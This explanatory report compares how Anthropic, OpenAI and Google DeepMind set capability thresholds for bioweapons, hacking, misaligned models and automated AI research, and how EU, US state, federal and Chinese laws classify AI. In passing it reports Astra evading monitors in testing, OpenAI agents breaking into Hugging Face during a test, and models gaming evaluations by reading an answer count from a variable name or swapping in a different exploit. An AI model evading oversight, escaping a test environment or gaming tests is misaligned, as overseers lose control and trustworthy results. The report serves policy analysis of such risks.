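Capability thresholds carry more duties than autonomy scales for agents, which carry few. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that does AI research, but they word them differently and attach different promises to them. The same model could cross a threshold at one company but not at another.

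### How the three schemes are built

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds in each area the company tracks. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open new ones. OpenAI tracks an ability this way only if it meets five criteria: the ability could plausibly lead to harm, it can be measured, the harm would be severe, the harm was out of reach with the tools people had in about 2021, and the damage would be either immediate or beyond repair. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In September, OpenAI still rated its Astra model by the 2025 definitions.

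Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide list if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

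Anthropic has dropped most of its original system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The levels at first ranked models, and each level had its own list of required controls. Since 2024 the term has meant a set of safeguards, and Anthropic now uses it only for safeguards it already has in place, such as ASL-3. For more capable models, it instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low, because it found fixed lists of future controls too rigid. It had also concluded in 2025 that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The single scales for agents had the same problem, since a model can be far ahead in biology but ordinary at research.

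Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the models of its lab Google DeepMind. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google works out how a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so, assuming no safeguards. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its CCLs, which should give it warning before a model reaches a CCL. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches a TCL, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and at a CCL it adds a safety case.

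### Biological and chemical weapons

The three companies come closest to each other here.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | None stated | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Let a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over more uses; warnings to policymakers |
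| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without people | None stated | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
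| Google, TCL | Help people with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | No generative AI | Assessment of the remaining risk before release |
| Google, CCL | Help the same people, with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | Recommended security level 2+, and a safety case before release |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same person, someone with scientific training but no experience of weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold describes that person by their resources instead. A graduate student with very little money fits all three descriptions, but a rich amateur might not fit Google DeepMind's.

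Only Google words its threshold in terms of expected harm. It still tests for abilities, and the definition leaves out safeguards, so this is a capability threshold, but where it is set depends on a judgement about harm. Google has to estimate how many people would misuse the ability and how much damage they would do. Two companies could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold, because one expected fewer attackers.

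The companies also differ on how bad an outcome must be to meet their thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. A model that could help a team develop a new weapon likely to kill 50,000 people would be a severe risk under OpenAI's definition but fall below Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

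The baselines matter because a model's danger is the risk it adds. Suppose that 1% of attempts to make a weapon would succeed without AI, and that each year's best model adds one percentage point. Each model looks like a small change from the year before, but measured from a fixed starting point, the fifth has raised the success rate from 1% to 6%. A company that uses a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with 2021 tools, can't dismiss that increase by calling each small step harmless.

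Even when a fixed baseline determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, competitors' models can affect what the company has to do about it. Google may accept a release more readily if another company already offers a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards, since the new release would add little danger. Anthropic can make the same argument, but it then has to state how high the overall risk is. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report.

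### Hacking

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, Google has one and Anthropic has none.

OpenAI's High level covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks from start to finish. It calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Critical, the level Astra reached, covers models that can attack many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises the same halt at this level as in biology.

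Google's cyber level covers models that help enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google recommends the same security as for its biology level and requires a safety case before release. It requires the safeguards against misuse only for release outside the company, so it could keep developing the model and using it internally.

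The two companies give different reasons. Google accepts that governments with large budgets might want to steal such a model, but it thinks automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage enough that tighter security would not justify the harm to innovation. OpenAI is more worried about attacks that nobody has seen before, because defenders cannot prepare for them. It also worries that a capable model could get past safeguards such as isolated test environments and monitoring, which would weaken the company's protection against every other risk.

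The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 supports OpenAI's concern. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, so rules that begin at release would have come too late. However, Google has other thresholds, for automated research and for misaligned models, that also cover risky internal uses.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers hacking, although a model that hacked its own developer could fall under the one for misaligned AI. Anthropic may still have protections against hacking elsewhere, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach and handles other concerns in places such as its usage rules. But a model with the abilities of OpenAI's Astra could face a halt under OpenAI's scheme and would need a safety case under Google's, while Anthropic's policy would require nothing because of the hacking ability itself.

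### Models that might work against their developers

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how a model is used. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors learn or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The same model could cross the threshold at a company that lets it run experiments but not at one that uses it to answer emails.

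Google's counterpart, one of its new TCLs, depends only on the model's capabilities. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the danger, including from internal use.

OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for deliberate underperformance in tests or the undermining of safeguards, which it lists for further research. If a model is rated High or Critical in another area, its safeguards must hold up against any such tendency OpenAI has found in it. Astra's evasion of monitors in testing would bear directly on Google's level. Under OpenAI's scheme, it would make the safeguards harder to justify but wouldn't change any rating.

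### AI that does AI research

All three companies fear that AI could speed up AI development until nobody can keep track of the risks. They disagree most about how to recognise this point.

| Threshold | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and more acceleration looks likely | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, reports with outside review |
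| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | Developers have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Recommended security level 3, and a safety case |
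| Google, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Recommended security level 4, and a safety case |

Some of these thresholds measure how fast a company or the field is progressing, rather than ability or harm. An ability test can give a warning before anyone uses the model for research, but a test of pace can give one only once the acceleration has begun or is clearly coming.

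A measure of pace also needs a unit. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold requires five times the pace, which in Anthropic's unit would be a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year (9⁵).

Four invented cases show how the definitions come apart:

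| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps researchers a great deal, but chip shortages keep overall progress at its old pace | Not crossed | Probably High | Not crossed |
| AI doubles the pace, and the trend is still rising | Crossed | Probably High, but not Critical | Acceleration, if double counts as "substantially" faster |
| AI makes progress five times as fast for six months | Crossed | Critical | Acceleration |
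| AI could replace the whole research staff at four times the cost, but nobody has tried it yet | Crossed | Critical only if the AI counts as "superhuman" | Probably neither, because the costs are not comparable |

In July 2026, Anthropic settled the first case, in which AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it by as much. It decided that the threshold would not apply, because the overall trend might simply continue. This is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it means that a company could come to depend wholly on AI to do its research without crossing this half of the definition.

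In the second case, Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the pace and OpenAI at five times, but OpenAI's threshold triggers a halt, while Anthropic's mostly triggers research, monitoring and reporting. Anthropic has promised to delay a model this capable in two situations: when it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong case that the danger is contained, and when all its close competitors can make such a case and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Ranking Anthropic as stricter based on the thresholds alone would therefore be wrong, or at least too confident.

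### How the companies rated their models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for self-improvement.

The High rating in biology rests on four tests of laboratory know-how. For three of them, OpenAI set the threshold at about the 80th percentile of human experts' scores. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used the experts' most common answers. Because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated the model's scores with every refusal counted as a success.

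| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two tests on its plain scores and three with the adjustment. The adjustment is sensible, since someone might get around the refusals, but it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. OpenAI suspects that the last two tests have become too easy and may retire them. It calls the rating a precaution, which is the best way to read it, because the scores don't show that a novice with Astra could make a weapon.

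To test whether Astra reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of biological design on a version of the model with some refusals disabled. Astra did not reach any of the thresholds. It came closest on predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the three newest tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, which it says was difficult. Its older tests also had problems. In one, some early versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable in the test's software.

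The hacking evidence is stronger but doesn't fully fit the wording. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

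Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition includes the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI read this wording strictly, but another company with the same definition and results could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many", and rated Astra only High.

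The self-improvement rating comes from tests on research tasks. In one, Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve, a score below the threshold for High. These tests are indirect evidence, because OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers as a group. A model that failed a fifth of these bugs could still save every researcher a lot of time.

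Anthropic had trouble with the same area. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it then used for full automation of entry-level AI research. But Anthropic (2026) added that this level of capability was getting hard to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. It took this precaution without first settling the rating, much as it had with ASL-3 in 2025.

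Google's alert thresholds add an intermediate result. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the CCL. OpenAI would place such a model at one level or the other.

### Which ratings can be compared

The thresholds are easiest to compare in biology, where OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both concern people with basic training and weapons that already exist. If each company treats one of its models as having reached its threshold, it is fair to conclude that both worry about the same kind of user. The models may still not be equally dangerous, because either company may be acting only on the possibility that its model has reached the threshold.

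A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff would surely also be as useful as a mid-career assistant to every OpenAI researcher, which would put it at OpenAI's High threshold for AI research. So if OpenAI is right that Astra is below High, Astra could not replace Anthropic's research staff either. The finding that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate a junior researcher's job doesn't show where it falls on OpenAI's scale, because it may still be an excellent assistant. The finding is also little help in judging whether Opus 4.6 meets Anthropic's current threshold, which concerns the whole staff or the pace of progress.

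OpenAI's hacking rating cannot be compared with Anthropic's policy. Google's hacking level covers some of the same models as OpenAI's High rating, but the overlap depends on how much damage Google expects.

Outside testers can give several companies' models the same test, which makes their scores easier to compare than the ratings. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that test. On another SecureBio test, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. As OpenAI notes, these figures exclude questions a model refused, so a model that refuses many questions is still hard to compare with others. Converting the companies' thresholds into a common unit would take more work.

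### The shared outline at twelve companies

The evaluator METR compared the safety policies that twelve companies had published by 2025, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and identified nine common elements. Most policies set capability thresholds, describe safeguards for release and measures to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and give conditions for halting a release or halting development. They also tend to cover how hard the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities, how often it will test, who is accountable, and how it will update the policy.

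The companies' policies differ more in content than in outline. Amazon set a single critical threshold for each danger, while Microsoft rated models from low to critical. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. This is a demanding condition, since a model that is only as helpful as a competitor's might not meet it. NVIDIA combined a model's abilities with its intended use and its autonomy. xAI's August 2025 policy included a requirement that models answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests. That measures how well the safeguards work, so a very capable model and a weak one could get the same result.

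The frameworks share an outline partly because of copying. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria were influenced by Meta's framework and that its reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

METR's count describes the policies in 2025, and the three discussed here have changed since. Anthropic replaced its fixed lists of future safeguards in February 2026, which loosened one of the shared elements. Google added its lower levels in April. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices compare with the requirements of new laws in California and Europe, and Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance separate. Policies are now harder to count because one company may have two documents that describe its thresholds.

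### Why the thresholds differ

The companies' thresholds differ partly because they have different ideas about where harm will come from. Google has an exploratory CCL for models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Google expects the harm from manipulation to build up slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so manipulation would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that the harm be immediate or beyond repair. The two companies may well agree about the facts and differ only about which risks their frameworks should cover.

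The tests differ too, partly because the companies have good reason to keep them private. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw to exploit. Astra failed, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Private tests make such shortcuts less likely. Other tests are hard to share because they rely on a company's internal work. OpenAI's debugging test uses bugs from its own experiments, and Google may judge its research thresholds partly by how much AI has sped up its own work. Nobody outside Google can repeat that measurement, but Google argues that it is reasonable because outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into using its models for AI research than it does.

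The thresholds may also differ because the companies and their products do. Each company measures automated research against its own researchers, so the same model could replace the staff at one company but not at another whose researchers work on harder problems. Google's framework allows it to publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and anyone can then remove the safeguards. A company that only sells access through its own servers can rely more on filters and monitoring. None of the three gives its products as the reason for its wording, so this explanation has less direct support than the others.

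The companies are most open about the last cause, that they don't know where the danger begins. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that its definition of automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". This uncertainty justifies different thresholds more than it justifies vague ones. Different thresholds can help show where the right one is, but only if each company states its own clearly enough for others to tell when a model has crossed it.

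Google and Anthropic agree more about security. Both describe the protection of model weights with a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which ranks security by how capable an attacker it can keep out. Google's level 2+ adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's second level. For fully automated AI research, both companies point to roughly level 4. Neither will commit to it alone, and Google says the whole field must adopt it.

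Anthropic recognises that its move from lists of controls to arguments for safety makes comparison even harder, writing that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would rather have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. If governments do this, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers have no reason to seek out the country with the weakest standards.

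## How laws sort AI models and systems

AI companies base their own thresholds on what a model can do, which outsiders find hard to check. Legislators have mostly sorted AI by facts that are easier to establish: what people use a system for, how much computing went into training a model, and how much money its developer earns. Several of these laws still leave the developer to decide which abilities are dangerous.

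### The EU's tiers by use

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems mainly by use. It has four groups:

- Prohibited practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour.
- High-risk systems, which are either safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or systems for uses on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing.
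- Systems with transparency duties. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, for example, and providers of image generators must mark the output as AI-made.
- Everything else, which has almost no duties.

The groups overlap, since a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to identify itself as an AI.

Under the AI Act, a system's purpose matters more than its autonomy. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that searches CVs using criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. The Commission counts this tool as high-risk because filtering candidates influences who gets the job. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines add that putting a "human in the loop" does not by itself change the classification. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a tool that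 needs a recruiter's approval would rank lower in autonomy than one that rejects applicants by itself, but the AI Act treats both as high-risk.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, does much of the sorting. It can take a system for a listed use out of the high-risk group by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. It must document this assessment, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

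In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One change narrows what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so features meant only for convenience or efficiency do not have one. This resembles J3016, in which a level depends on what the maker designed a feature to do. But the EU kept a safeguard that J3016 lacks, under which a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose.

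The Digital Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk rules. As of early December 2026, the timetable is:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| New bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
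| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | August 2, 2028 (previously August 2027) |

The EU says it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that would apply them were late. The delay may still have effects after the rules begin, because a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system by then can generally keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

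### The presumption above 10^25 operations

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, need a different rule because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The Act classifies the most powerful as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of such risks: making biological or chemical weapons easier to develop, losing control of autonomous models, and spreading discrimination or disinformation on a large scale.

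Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold.

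Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as how many people use it. The provider can then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

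All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

### Tiers that each provider writes for itself

The Act doesn't define how much systemic risk is too much. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, asks each company that signs it to decide this for its own models. The company defines risk tiers in advance by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. CSET notes that the company also decides how much risk it will accept. It should release the model only if every systemic risk is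 acceptable by that standard. The tests are never exact, so the company has to leave a safety margin, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

One company might set its biology limit at a model that helps novices make a known weapon, while another sets it at a model that helps experts design a new one. If both make a reasonable case for their limits, both could comply with the Code while treating the same model differently. The Code mainly prevents a company from moving its limit after seeing the test results.

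As with the coffee labels, a shared procedure makes each company's tiers more credible without making them easier to compare.

Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they meet the Act. The European Union describes codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect", and the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal implementing act. But providers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risk whether or not they sign.

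### Three American states with one template

California passed its frontier-AI law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted closely related laws. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

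| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Documents from every frontier developer | A report with each new model; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Same, but within 72 hours | Same, but within 72 hours |
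| Extra documents from large ones | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including for internal use | Also a disclosure statement every two years | Also a yearly disclosure statement from 2027; framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Who receives the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency; the attorney general also gets incident reports |

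The audit is the biggest difference. Only Illinois requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers both the size of the harm and how the model contributes to it. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight", or by evading the control of its developer or user.

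The weapons clause covers a model that helps a human attacker, but the cyberattack clause covers only a model that acts without meaningful oversight. On a plain reading, a gang that directed a model throughout an attack on a hospital network could kill 60 people without meeting the definition. The cyberattack clause also requires a judgement about autonomy but provides no scale for making it. If a gang member approved each step after a quick glance, lawyers could argue over whether that oversight was "meaningful".

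The states also set their harm thresholds much lower than companies do. A weapon likely to kill 200 people would count as a catastrophic risk in California but fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts in the thousands. A company therefore can't always comply by publishing its existing framework, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic handle their legal duties in separate documents.

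### How company frameworks became a legal requirement

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. California's legislature wrote the practice into law two years later with SB 53. The bill's findings, which AGORA reproduces, call such frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but add that not all developers were reporting enough. New York's findings repeat this almost word for word.

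A large developer's framework must cover its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its internal governance and how it will update the document. METR found most of these elements in company policies. The laws allow for "multiple-tiered thresholds", like OpenAI's, but none of them defines a tier. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty.

Legislators had political as well as practical reasons to build on what companies were already doing. California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how a report on frontier AI for the governor then emphasised transparency, and how Senator Scott Wiener put its findings into SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that transparency is the right place to start because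 AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that two large developers can both obey the law with thresholds that nobody can compare.

States have also borrowed from the federal government and from each other. The 10^26 figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but all three state laws still use the number. New York at first used compute to decide which developers were large, then switched to California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests this could help companies comply in several states. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as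 essentially a national framework.

The states converged quickly, partly because of the economics of standards. A developer that sells across the country gains a lot when states use the same definitions, and a state gives up little by copying a number. The states didn't try to agree on what makes a model dangerous, which would be much harder.

The state laws also allow a limited crosswalk to federal rules. If a federal incident-reporting rule is at least roughly as strict as the state's, the state can let developers follow it instead. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required outside audits.

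### The bills before Congress

The closest federal relative of the state laws is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July 2026, it used the same 10^26 threshold for models, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has the states' figures for catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion. But the bill sorted developers into three tiers, partly by how much they spend on AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets them out:

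| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. A test that counts spending covers a start-up that has raised billions for training but has few customers, while the states' revenue test would miss it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, used the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

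The FRONTIER Act also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than state laws do. Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that neither had to cause harm to count under the FRONTIER Act, and suggests that a model breaking out of its test environment would count. If so, the bill would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, while the state definitions probably would not.

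Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other proposals were before Congress in early December. The newsletter Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and that a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law.

On September 29, 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so a simple CV filter can now be called "Super Intelligence" in a federal document without becoming subject to new legal duties. Elsewhere the term usually means AI far beyond human ability, so anyone reading about "super intelligence" rules will have to check which meaning applies.

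### China's grading by reach and influence

China's main AI rules have no compute threshold. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require regulators to grade services by how far they can shape public opinion or mobilise people, what content they carry, how many users they have, how important their data is, and how much they interfere with users' behaviour. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI also call for supervision by class and grade. They require providers of public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

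These rules treat political influence as a reason for more oversight, but it doesn't appear in the American state laws. More recent Chinese guidance is closer to the company frameworks. Version 2.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, proposes grading risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The EU and the American states mostly handle these three properties separately. Combining them means the ranking depends on how each is weighted, as with the agent scales, so a very capable system with few users could rank above or below a simple one with millions.

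### One model under each regime

A hypothetical company with $300 million in yearly revenue trains a language model using 5 × 10^25 operations. It sells a hiring tool, built on this model, that ranks job applicants for employers in Dublin, Chicago and Shanghai.

| Regime | Class | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | Presumed systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office sees the training compute and the developer's risk assessment |
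| EU rules for uses | High-risk from December 2027 | The AI Office can examine the tool, and Irish authorities can examine how the employer uses it |
| California, New York, Illinois | Not a frontier model | The state offices receive nothing under these laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not a frontier model | The federal regulator would receive nothing |
| China | Probably outside the generative AI measures if only employers can use it | The authorities would receive an algorithm filing if it were a public service that could shape opinion |

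The same model is therefore among the most closely regulated in the EU but falls below California's lowest threshold. Other laws may still apply to the tool. Illinois, for example, bans employment discrimination through AI.

Within the EU, supervision also depends on who built the tool. The AI Office supervises both the model and the tool here because the same company developed them. Since the Digital Omnibus, it also supervises both when the developers are two companies in the same group. If an unrelated Irish firm had built the tool on the model, Irish authorities would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise only the model. An official investigating biased shortlists might then need test results from one company and training details from another.

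Small changes to the example move the company between classes. The state laws count later training as well as the original run, so if the company used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. The company would then have to publish a report with the new version and report serious incidents. It still wouldn't need a safety framework, because its revenue is only $300 million. But if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have counted it as large.

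### Why legislators keep compute thresholds

Critics such as the Frontier Model Forum argue persuasively that training compute is a poor proxy for danger, and legislators know this too. The European Commission accepts that some smaller models may pose systemic risk because they reach many people or because developers build other tools around them. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that this might require another law.

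Any fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. The same ability would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year, well below the American threshold, and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, below the EU's. Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models. Crowell & Moring gives projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a few leading models could eventually cover hundreds while missing smaller ones with the abilities that first caused concern.

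The main argument for a compute threshold is that developers plan and pay for compute in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold (recital 112 of the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya). A capability threshold would require tests of a finished or nearly finished model, and some risks, such as theft of the weights, begin before a model reaches that stage. Without a measure like compute, legislators would also need another way to decide which developers have to run those tests.

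When California's Department of Technology considers updates to the state's definitions, it has to weigh whether a company can tell in advance if the law applies to it, how simple the answer is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders without the training records can often only estimate how much compute a company used.

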